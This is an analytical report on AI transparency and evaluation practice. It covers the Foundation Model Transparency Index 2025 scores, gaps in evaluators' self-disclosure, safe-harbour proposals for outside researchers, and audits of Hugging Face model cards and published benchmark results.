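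Funders and developers have similar priorities. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a large grant-maker's call for better capability tests, requires new benchmarks to be relevant to global catastrophic risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". Both descriptions easily cover a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but not a test of how well it answers in Yoruba.

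There are good reasons to test for catastrophic risks, and these evaluators don't claim to cover everything. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay critical of the field, quotes UK AISI as acknowledging that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". But a reader who sees respected outside evaluators named in a system card could easily assume they also checked the model for bias or privacy problems.

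### What evaluators leave out about themselves

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025. Thirteen came from developers and seven from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on each of the nine items in their proposed template. As in the release-report study, the scores measured how much a report disclosed, so an evaluator could get full marks for explaining why nobody had reviewed its work.

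The average score across all nine areas was 0.86. Reports scored highest on describing their limitations (1.30) and what they evaluated (1.25). They scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on integrity (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were chosen, who paid them and any conflicts of interest. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations. Only seven gave any information on access, computing power or time.

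Only three reports scored above 0 on integrity, all from developers (one from Cohere and two from Google). Even these mostly described contracts with people who took the tests to provide a human comparison, rather than with the evaluators. All seven reports from outside evaluators scored 0. METR's report on OpenAI's o1, for example, has no information on how METR was selected or whether anyone paid for the work. Some evaluators may publish this information elsewhere, as Epoch AI does with its client list, but the study looked only at the reports.

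The average of all nine scores is about 1.0 for the seven outside reports and 0.8 for the developers' 13, a much smaller difference than the one between 2.64 and 0.77. The two studies measured different things, and 20 reports is a small sample, but outside evaluators' advantage in describing their tests doesn't seem to extend to describing themselves.

These omissions matter because finding no problem in two days with an early version of a model is weaker evidence about the released model than finding none in six weeks with the final version. None of the 20 reports explained when its findings would go out of date, for instance after further training. The problem could be partly habit, since a report writer whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed mentioned time pressure and the belief that technical details were enough.

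Few rules require evaluators to disclose more. Of the 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, eight required or recommended reporting on integrity, and two required or recommended reporting on access and resources. Canada's industry ministry, ISED, has since proposed principles in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that call for enough information to judge an evaluation's quality and limits.

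### Access to closed models

Developers also decide who can look inside a closed model. The Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to 16 experts from companies, universities and civil society for *Under the radar?* (2024), which concluded that evaluation was voluntary and that people without an existing relationship with a company had limited access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that policies in the UK and US encouraged outside access without requiring it, and that the EU AI Act set no minimum conditions.

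After release, anyone who accepts the developer's terms can open an account. These terms generally ban attempts to produce hateful or otherwise harmful output, which is what evaluators do when they test for toxicity. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. A suspension can also stop a researcher's other projects on the same model.

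Longpre and colleagues report that this uncertainty leads some researchers to wait and see what happens to others before starting similar work. Some share findings only with close contacts or choose milder subjects. They also report that applicants to the companies' own access programmes may never hear back, and that there is a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps.

These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's researchers and their colleagues, so they can't show how much research the terms have prevented. Sensitive content is the most heavily studied category in Reuel and colleagues' count, although its tests are among the most likely to break the terms, so the terms clearly haven't stopped this work altogether. But the count includes only published studies, not those that researchers abandoned. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through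 Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop discussion in which Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on law for security researchers, said real examples of deterred research would help the case for legal protection.

Even with a secure account, an outsider often can't tell why a closed system gave no answer. The model may have refused, a separate filter may have blocked the question, or the website may have cut off the reply. This matters for a bias test, because a filter that blocks questions about one religion more than another is a different fault from bias in the model itself. The developer may also change the model halfway through a study, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

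### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). In return, researchers would follow rules on reporting flaws and protecting users' privacy. Developers could let universities or nonprofits approve accounts, or give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal.

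One objection is that people with bad intentions could pose as researchers. The legal promise handles this fairly well because it protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. The technical promise is harder to keep because a company may have to decide quickly whether someone asking for hate speech is studying it or spreading it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a summary by some of the same researchers, acknowledges this difficulty but argues that independent reviewers could help.

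After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere already allowed deliberate stress testing, though without an explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic had policies protecting security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which would give little reassurance to a researcher planning to publish embarrassing findings.

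Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. OpenAI runs a network of outside testers. CyberScoop reports that the company selects the members, commissions their work and may use some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers can find serious flaws, but they don't choose what to investigate.

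In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard statement that other companies can adopt to protect good-faith AI research, as SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees not to take legal action over such research and to waive terms that would restrict it. The statement covers only systems the company owns or controls. Laws could offer broader protection, but Geiger pointed out that existing rules for security testing don't clearly cover research on bias, discrimination or toxicity.

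A safe harbour would mainly help outsiders study subjects they can test by using the model, such as bias and leaks of private data. It wouldn't give them access to the developer's records on labellers' pay or electricity use.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, including to internal systems, staff and documents. METR did the first such assessment in March 2026, at Anthropic, and found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Similar access could let an evaluator check electricity records or contracts with data-labelling firms, but the assessments so far have been short and narrow, and METR's assessment covered monitoring rather than labour or energy.

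## Company scores on transparency indices

A transparency index scores companies on how much they disclose, using the same questions for all of them. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is housed at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and has had three editions since October 2023. Its 100 indicators are yes-or-no questions about whether a company discloses a specific piece of information, and each yes earns one point.

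*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on one flagship model each, and the average score was 41 out of 100. It came out in December 2025 and seems to be the latest edition as of early December 2026.

The index covers only 13 companies, compared with the 54 developers in Reuel and colleagues' count, and it leaves out universities and non-profits. But it includes subjects that the count of release reports did not, such as who uses a model. Companies also get credit for information they first disclose in their answers to the index.

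### How the scoring works

In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, including data, labour, computing and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, such as its capabilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, including who uses the model and which uses the company forbids.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies in April 2025 and asked each for a report addressing every indicator. Seven agreed: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and two smaller companies that sell models to businesses, AI21 Labs and Writer. The researchers wrote the reports for six others they considered too important to leave out. They searched company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings by hand, while an AI agent searched independently for the same information. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed for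 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found for eight. The researchers checked the agent's findings and did all the scoring.

Two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to make a first reply. Companies corrected or added to their answers on an average of about 19 indicators, which raised their scores by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The 9.71 average seems to cover only seven companies, probably those that wrote their own reports, because whole-number gains across 13 companies can't average 9.71.

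| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Who wrote the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
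| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers |

The lowest scores may be a little too low. Of the six companies that did not write reports, only Anthropic and DeepSeek engaged with their drafts. The other four scored lowest, and the researchers may have missed some of what those companies publish. Even with ten more points, xAI and Midjourney would be well below the median of 35.

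IBM's score of 95 is the highest in any edition. Wan and colleagues disclose that Stanford's centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the scores. Readers can partly check this, because the centre publishes every company's answers with the reason for each score.

### How companies earn the point for data labour

One indicator, "data laborer practices", covers the people who write or label new training data. For each of its five largest sources of such data, a company must report what these workers earn, any country where at least a quarter of them work, and what protections they have. The sample answer in the scoring notes includes an imaginary vendor that pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month.

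IBM earned the point without giving any of these details. It answered "Not applicable" in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, stating that it acquired no new human-generated data. However, IBM also lists Scale as a company it licenses data from, and the scoring notes cite Scale AI as an example of a source of human-generated data. People may therefore have been paid to write or label some of the data IBM licensed, but the report has no information about any such pay.

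In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company answers that it is "not aware" of labour practices at the third parties whose employees produced its data. The scoring rules allow this answer, so Writer earned the point. The same report describes Writer's instructions to annotators, who included medical and legal experts, but not what they were paid.

Wan and colleagues adopted this leniency to credit companies that admit what they lack, since suppliers hold some of the information. Writer's admission that it does not know how its suppliers treat their workers is useful. But the point then covers three very different situations: a company that reports wages, one that states it used no such workers, and one that does not know.

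AI21 Labs probably earned the point too, since it missed only one of the 12 indicators on acquiring data. Its answer on data sources in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* does not mention data made by people, so the company may have earned the point the same way IBM did. In 2024, several companies similarly gained points on labour by clarifying that they did not use any, so a higher score on this subject does not necessarily mean that the public knows more about anyone's pay.

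### Which companies disclose social impacts

The table shows how many companies earned credit for each of the indicators closest to the seven impact categories. The counts come from Wan and colleagues' results and the company reports.

| Information disclosed | Companies out of 13 | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used in the final training run | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| Carbon emissions from the final training run | 3 | IBM, Meta, Writer |
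| Water used in the final training run | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| Cost of building the model | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| Languages in the training data | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| Data workers' pay, location and protections | At least 2 | IBM, Writer and probably AI21 Labs |
| Results of risk evaluations, at release | 4 | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk evaluations | 1 | IBM |

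IBM and Writer account for most of these points. Of the other 11 companies, which include the makers of the most widely used chatbots, only Meta disclosed anything about the environmental impact of training, and none disclosed what its model cost to build. Wan and colleagues note that the models thought to have used the most computing power come from the companies that disclose the least about it.

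IBM's environmental figures are easy to follow. The company multiplied 832,102 hours of chip time by 700 watts per chip, then by 1.3 to cover the data centre's other electricity use, for a total of 757 megawatt-hours. At the US average of 0.39 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, this comes to 295 tonnes. For water, IBM used its own data centre's measured rate of 2.83 litres per kilowatt-hour, which gives 2.1 million litres.

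But a point does not guarantee that a figure is correct or that it describes the right model. The index lists IBM's flagship model as Granite 3.3, while these figures are for Granite 3.0. IBM also reports that training took 120 days on 768 chips, yet 768 chips running continuously would reach 832,102 hours in about 45 days. Long pauses or a period with fewer chips might explain the difference, but IBM earned the points for training time and hardware without explaining it.

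Companies scored lowest on training data, earning an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing its size, languages and subject matter and for giving outsiders access to it. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points in this area. The averages were 26% for computing, 25% for usage and 29% for impact, which covers the products and customers that rely on the model.

Poor disclosure of usage makes other figures less useful. Some developers publish the environmental impact of an average chatbot exchange, but readers can't calculate the total without the number of exchanges, which most companies do not release. IBM and Writer know less about usage than their high scores suggest. They earned those scores partly by explaining that they lack information from the businesses that use their models.

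Companies are more open about what their models can do than about the risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, and four published risk evaluations at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue its developer. All 13 also publish which uses they permit and prohibit, which gives them some protection if a customer misuses the model.

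### Did transparency decline in 2025?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the latest results. Companies withdrew some information, but this accounts for less than half of the 17-point fall.

The index did not score the same companies in both years. Nine companies were in both editions, and their average fell by five or six points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, while the five companies scored only in 2024 averaged more than 60. Replacing those five with the newcomers accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the overall average. The averages for release reports have the same problem.

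The way the researchers gathered information also changed, as all 14 developers in the 2024 edition wrote their own reports but only seven did in 2025. A company that writes its own report can disclose things that no outsider could find, such as how it organises its staff. In 2025, companies that wrote reports scored 54 on average, compared with 25 for those that did not.

Some of that difference exists because companies willing to write a report are more open anyway. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that require public evidence, such as open weights and terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of those six points and the others averaged 3.5, a much smaller gap.

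For the seven companies that wrote reports in both years, the average score fell by only one or two points, which does not look like an industry-wide collapse in transparency. Large gains at IBM and Writer nearly offset large losses at Meta and OpenAI. However, the group is small, and the companies that stopped taking part may be the ones that became more secretive.

Even these comparisons rely on different questions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition, but for 2025 Wan and colleagues kept only nine of them unchanged, adapted 36 from older ones and added 55 new ones. They also made several of the adapted indicators stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that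 published the same information in 2024 and 2025 could therefore have lost points.

The cleanest test would be to compare scores on the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues do not give an average for these, but they do give examples of companies that stopped disclosing something. These are better evidence of a decline than the averages, because they do not depend on how strict the scoring was:

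- In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024). In 2025 it gave no figure, and it also stopped disclosing energy use and emissions.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. It had also described how its staff and software caught people breaking its usage policies, and the later system card for its o3 model has much less on this.
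- Meta listed the categories of risk it had considered for Llama 2, including discrimination and unqualified medical advice. It published no such list for Llama 4, and no technical report either.

Some of the other examples are weaker. Mistral lost the point for open weights because the index scored a different product each year, an open model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Meta lost a point because it no longer gave the number of chips it used, but it did publish total chip hours, which are more useful for estimating energy.

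IBM and Writer became more open, while Meta and OpenAI became less so. The changes at Google, Amazon and Anthropic are small enough that the new indicators could explain them. Meta's drop fits the decline in its release reports that Reuel and colleagues found by a different method.

### Why companies refuse

In 2025, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Adobe, Baidu, Cohere and 01.AI declined. Stability AI and Zhipu AI did not reply.

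Wan and colleagues give three of the reasons they heard, without naming the companies. One company did not see itself as an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses, and a third was too busy.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with the results because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask about training data and testing, and is more likely to ask than someone choosing a chatbot for personal use.

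Declining to take part in the index does not always mean that a company publishes little. Cohere declined, but its release reports scored better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's in Reuel and colleagues' count. Anthropic did not write a report for the index, but it replied at length to the researchers' draft and came fourth.

Companies that took part also gave reasons for leaving answers out. Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that details of its training data could help someone poison the data, and that figures on computing could reveal trade secrets. It also cited the lack of a standard way to report environmental impacts.

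That last objection has some force, since Meta got two very different emissions figures for Llama 4 using accepted methods. But a company can address this by explaining how it reached its figure, as IBM did.

Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to withhold information about training data. Wan and colleagues argue that such pressures cannot be the whole explanation, because IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM's score does show that a company can disclose fully if it wants to, but OpenAI and Google might lose more by doing so. IBM's figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters that cost about $10 million to build, so its competitors probably have less to learn from them.

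### What the index covers on bias and other risks

The index covers little of the content of social impact evaluations. Earlier editions had separate indicators for unintentional harms, such as bias, and for malicious uses, such as disinformation, but the 2025 edition has a single indicator for publishing the results of risk evaluations. Companies draw up their own lists of risks, and nine of the 13 disclosed theirs. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that these lists may be narrower than lists written by civil society groups or policymakers.

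IBM's answer shows how little detail a company needs to give to earn a point on the index. IBM reported seven scores for Granite 3.0 from a test called ATTAQ, where higher is better, including 0.85 for discrimination and 0.81 for leaks of personal information. The 0.85 doesn't show which groups the model treated worse, or how much worse. On Reuel and colleagues' scale, scores like these with no further explanation would get a 2. IBM gets one point for them, the same as OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish long system cards.

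To earn this point, a company must also publish the results when it releases the model. A thorough bias study published six months later earns nothing, so a missing point does not prove that the company never published an evaluation.

No indicator specifically covers how well a model works for different groups or languages, which was the main requirement of the 2018 model card. The closest indicator covers the languages in the training data. IBM reports that about 80% of its documents are in English and 0.19% in Arabic, while Writer reports 82% and 1.7%. Like a datasheet, these figures do not show how well either model answers in Arabic.

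The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, a more recent review by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, does not use point scores. It examined what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models after release, using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. The leading organisations had made "significant" progress on sharing usage information, so the index's low scores on that subject may already be out of date for some of them.

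The coalition found less progress elsewhere. The public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report environmental impacts in different ways, which makes them hard to compare. They have published research on the risks AI poses to entry-level jobs, but none on the abuse of workers in their own supply chains or on how they source that labour.

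## Automated surveys of model cards and published scores

Reading release reports by hand limits a study to a few hundred models, whereas software can search every model card on Hugging Face. These searches show much lower rates of reporting than the count of 186 release reports. In the best-known survey, about 2% of cards had anything on environmental impact, compared with 41% of release reports. The rates differ partly because most models on Hugging Face are not major releases by well-known developers, and partly because the software can miss information that a developer published in another document.

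### Model cards in 2022

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied the models that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT launched. Fewer than half of the 74,970 models had a card, but the 32,111 that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers' software searched each card for keywords that indicated the usual sections. A mention of CO2, for instance, counted as a section on environmental impact. This method shows whether a card mentions a subject, but not how well the card covers it.

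| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even the 2% overstates how many people chose to report emissions. Two tools that build a model and write part of its card, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, generated 542 of the 639 environmental sections. That leaves 97 cards, or 0.3% of the total. It is encouraging, though, that software can fill in a field that people leave blank.

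Liang and colleagues found that developers tended to report one figure for a whole test set, so many evaluation sections would not have met the 2018 model card's requirement to report results by group. Sections on limitations and evaluation were also becoming less common, while sections on training and the environment were becoming more common.

These figures cover typical uploads to Hugging Face in 2022, such as a model for generating tweets about Indian politics, so they are a poor guide to what large developers publish today.

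### Do better cards attract users?

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card leads more people to download a model. A team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. The new cards averaged nearly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

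They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the control group (2.4%). Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no clear change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both batches and the control models were measured over the same holiday. The evidence for an increase therefore comes from 16 models. Even if the increase was real, the experiment can't show which part of the card caused it. Users may have wanted instructions for running the model rather than information about its biases.

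### Why later surveys disagree

Later surveys give figures from zero to 60% for roughly the same subject:

- *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a survey of 159,000 Hugging Face models by Pepe and colleagues, in which 18% reported information on bias.
- Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, cite a study of 61,665 model cards, of which 16.8% had an ethics section.
- *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found something on bias and fairness in about 60% of 100 cards, though it was often superficial.
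- *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found the field for ethical considerations empty for all of its roughly 98,000 models.

The 60% figure probably reflects an unusually well-documented sample. More than 90% of those 100 cards included evaluation metrics, while only 15% of the cards in the 2022 survey had an evaluation section.

The zero almost certainly reflects a problem with the software. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into an AI system, and a program usually generates it from the model card. In this survey, the fields for intended use and metrics were also empty for every model, although many cards on Hugging Face cover both. The program apparently did not map those parts of the card to its own fields. It did find limitations for 16.7% of models, close to the 17.4% in 2022.

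The same survey found energy consumption for only 19 models, or 0.02%. Developers of some of the other models may have published figures that the program missed. Xu and colleagues give the example of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A generator from the security organisation OWASP found the technical paper for OLMo 2 7B but listed the model's energy use as missing. The paper reports 131 megawatt-hours for the main training run and about 52 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

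*The Hidden AI Race* (2025), which studied emissions figures on model cards posted up to June 2024, had to exclude models because many developers had not supplied the required details.

### Following the links from a model card

Xu and colleagues measured how much a survey misses if it covers only model cards. They chose 26 models from 10 publishers, all able to write code, and collected the documents that each card links to, such as technical papers and dataset cards. They checked these documents for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, including consent, wages and emissions.

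Google's language model Gemma 4 31B answered five yes-or-no questions about each document's coverage of each aspect. The first was whether the document mentioned the aspect, and the last was whether it gave something a reader could check, such as a figure or a link. The score is the number of yeses before the first no, so it runs from 0 to 5. Two of the researchers scored a sample of 230 cases without seeing the model's answers. The model's scores matched theirs in 76% of cases, after adjustment for how they had drawn the sample.

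| Aspect | Average, card only | Average, with linked documents | Models with nothing in any document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1.15 | 3.15 | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 0.77 | 2.58 | 31% |
| Energy consumption | 2.58 | 3.96 | 12% |
| Emissions and pollution | 0.19 | 1.35 | 73% |
| Fair wages | 0.00 | 1.04 | 73% |
| Working conditions | 0.15 | 0.54 | 85% |
| All 20 aspects | 1.77 | 2.82 | 34% |

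Each model's score was the highest that any of its documents earned, so adding documents could not lower it. But fairness scores rose by two points, so a survey of cards alone would greatly underestimate what these publishers disclose about fairness. Most of the overall increase came from documents that software can find easily because they are listed in the card's structured data.

The links helped much less with labour. A paper on the StarCoder model, which reports an hourly rate of $7.30, was the only publisher's own document to get full marks on wages. Two IBM models also got full marks because their cards link to Nvidia's card for the HelpSteer dataset, which got full marks for naming the standards its contractor uses to set pay, though it gives no amount. The Foundation Model Transparency Index can also give a good score on wages where no wage has been published.

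Following links can also credit a model with figures reported for other models. StarCoder2-15B got full marks on emissions because of a paper that reports them only for the 3B and 7B versions. Code Llama has two published emissions figures for what looks like the same thing. Its card gives 65.3 tonnes for training nine models, while the paper gives 228.55 tonnes for twelve.

The choice of documents can reverse an apparent trend. Xu and colleagues looked for changes of three points or more between one release and the next. Using the cards alone, they found 14 declines and 7 improvements. When they included linked documents, they found 7 declines and 16 improvements, though two of the improvements came from a paper about a different model. Emissions reporting for OLMo did get worse, but the cards don't show this because none of the four OLMo cards in the sample mentions emissions. The papers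 on the first two generations report emissions of about 70 and 154 tonnes, while the OLMo 3 report gives no figure.

The count of release reports mostly avoids this problem because it covers all of a developer's launch documents. Surveys of model cards alone are a better measure of what a user sees on a model's page than of what its developer has disclosed.

### How the Evaluation Cards audit matches results

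Test results also appear outside model cards, in places such as leaderboards, papers and company blogs, each with its own format. In June 2026 Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues used their Evaluation Cards template to audit about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the public database that the results come from. Volunteers contribute test results, and software converts them to a common format. The database and the audit are projects of EvalEval, a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI. Some of the same people worked on the count of release reports, so the two studies are not fully independent.

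Before comparing results, the software has to work out which ones concern the same model and the same benchmark. It does this in four steps:

1. It splits each record into single scores. For example, one record for GPT-4o contains scores on five benchmarks and their average. The software separates all six and labels the average so that it does not count as another benchmark.
2. It standardises spelling, so that "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" become the same name. Every Eval Ever's list of its 25 most tested models shows why this is necessary, because "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appear as separate models with more than 600 results each.
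3. It looks up each name in a table of known aliases. "openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20" becomes GPT-4o, with the date stored separately. A name with no match stays as it is.
4. It attaches a description of the benchmark if there is one. Another program writes these descriptions from papers and web pages, and 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one.

Ghosh and colleagues checked samples of the matches by hand. The software was right for 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of metrics (the scoring rules) and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the errors were independent, about two thirds of results would have all three correct. The real share may be higher, since common names are probably easier to match than rare ones. But the researchers had refined the matching rules on the same data, so accuracy on new data could be lower.

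The software may report a false disagreement if it merges two different benchmarks, or miss that several organisations tested the same thing if it splits one benchmark in two.

### What the four signals show

For each result or benchmark, the software calculates four measures, which Ghosh and colleagues call signals.

| Signal | What the software checks | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test | 96.5% of entries lack at least one |
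| Completeness | How many of 28 fields describing the benchmark and its results have content | Median of 10.7% |
| Provenance | Who reported the result, and whether anyone else did | One party only for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same test differ by more than 5% of the scale | 94 of 181 groups with several sources do |

For most tests, the reproducibility signal requires only two settings, the temperature (which controls randomness) and the maximum length of an answer. About 94% of entries lack the temperature and 96% lack the maximum length. For tests of AI agents, the signal also requires the testing software, the test plan and the limits on the agent. Every entry for an agent test lacks the plan and the limits.

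The reproducibility check does not require the prompt, so many tests could not be repeated even with both settings. In the Qwen experiment on stereotypes, asking for a story instead of a memo was enough to change the result of a bias audit. A bias test could pass the check without its record showing which of the two the model had to write.

Batzner and colleagues found further obstacles when they reran 14 benchmarks on three models. For one benchmark, the same instructions selected different test questions because the order of the data had changed. For another, one model had scored zero and the official records contained blank answers from it, but it produced real answers in the rerun.

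The median completeness score of 10.7% mainly reflects how many benchmarks have an attached description, so it is limited evidence of how well creators document their benchmarks. A benchmark scores 10.7% when three of the 28 fields are filled, and two thirds of the benchmarks have no attached description. Among GPT-5's results, the 64 benchmarks with a description score 93% on completeness, and the rest score 11%. Many of the low-scoring benchmarks may have detailed papers that nobody has yet converted into a description.

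The finding on provenance is more solid, though incomplete coverage also affects it, since a second result may exist outside the database. A reader who consults the database will still usually find only one party's score for a given model and benchmark, with no other party's score to compare it to.

The paper finds that about half of scores from several sources disagree, but this covers only 181 groups of scores, out of more than 50,000 entries. Each group contains scores from different organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric. The paper also reports disagreement in only 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs of model and benchmark with scores from more than one party. This lower figure probably includes many pairs with no two scores on the same metric.

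The result also depends on how the software groups scores. For the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the paper reports six models with a gap above the threshold, while a screenshot of the project's website shows 82 out of 172. Chance also affects the result, since on a test with 30 questions, a difference of two correct answers is more than 5%.

Some of the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The website screenshot shows two MMLU-Pro scores for the model QwQ-32B, 76.4 from one source and 12.0 from another. GPT-5's scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9%. Another of the paper's examples, which gives MMLU-Pro scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2", may mix up different sizes of the model, because the paper does not specify which size each organisation tested.

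### Two scores that cannot be compared

Batzner and colleagues give an example in which two correct calculations of perplexity produce very different scores for the same model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower scores are better. Researchers often use it to check whether compressing a model has made it worse.

To calculate perplexity, an evaluator adds up the model's prediction errors over the whole text. Call this total L. The evaluator then divides L by the length of the text, which may be a number of tokens or a number of words:

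- perplexity per token = e^(L ÷ number of tokens)
- perplexity per word = e^(L ÷ number of words)

For Meta's Llama-2-7B, on the same text and with the same L, the first formula gives 5.47 and the second gives 8.79. The second score is higher only because the text has fewer words than tokens, so the same total is divided by a smaller number.

Suppose one paper reports 5.47 for the original model and another reports 8.79 for a compressed version, and both call the figure "perplexity". A reader would probably conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, when it might have had no effect.

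There is also no standard conversion between the two scores, because each model divides text into tokens in its own way. The scores imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama-2-7B on this text, and the same calculation gives about 1.05 for OPT-6.7B. The audit's 5% rule is little help here because perplexity has no maximum, so there is no fixed scale to take 5% of.

Bias tests can have a similar problem with refusals. Suppose a model gives 12 stereotyped answers to 100 questions and refuses to answer 40 of the others. Its stereotyping rate is 12% if the evaluator includes the refusals in the total and 20% if the evaluator excludes them. A database that stores only the percentage cannot show which method the evaluator used.

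### What an empty field means

The audit compares developers with outside evaluators on 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which the database has results from both. The developers' entries contain none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contain 16.6% of them on average. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the reporting gap is worse when developers test their own models.

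That conclusion holds only if an empty field means the developer did not publish the setting, but Every Eval Ever leaves a field empty whenever a setting is unknown. A setting can be unknown for at least three reasons. The developer may never have published it, may have published it in a paper that nobody searched for the setting, or may have published it in a source that a leaderboard copied without the details. The EvalEval Coalition's website also treats empty fields as unpublished settings when it describes every absent field as "a claim not made".

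Whether the database records the settings behind a score depends heavily on how the score enters it. Three of the converters read the logs of common testing programs and automatically copy the temperature and maximum length when the log has them. Others read leaderboards and websites that may not list settings. For example, Batzner and colleagues describe the converter for LLM Stats, a site that collects scores from many benchmarks, as keeping prices, links to sources and the amount of text a model can handle, but they do not mention temperature or answer length. If developers' scores mostly arrive through sites like this, their settings would be missing even if the developers had reported them carefully.

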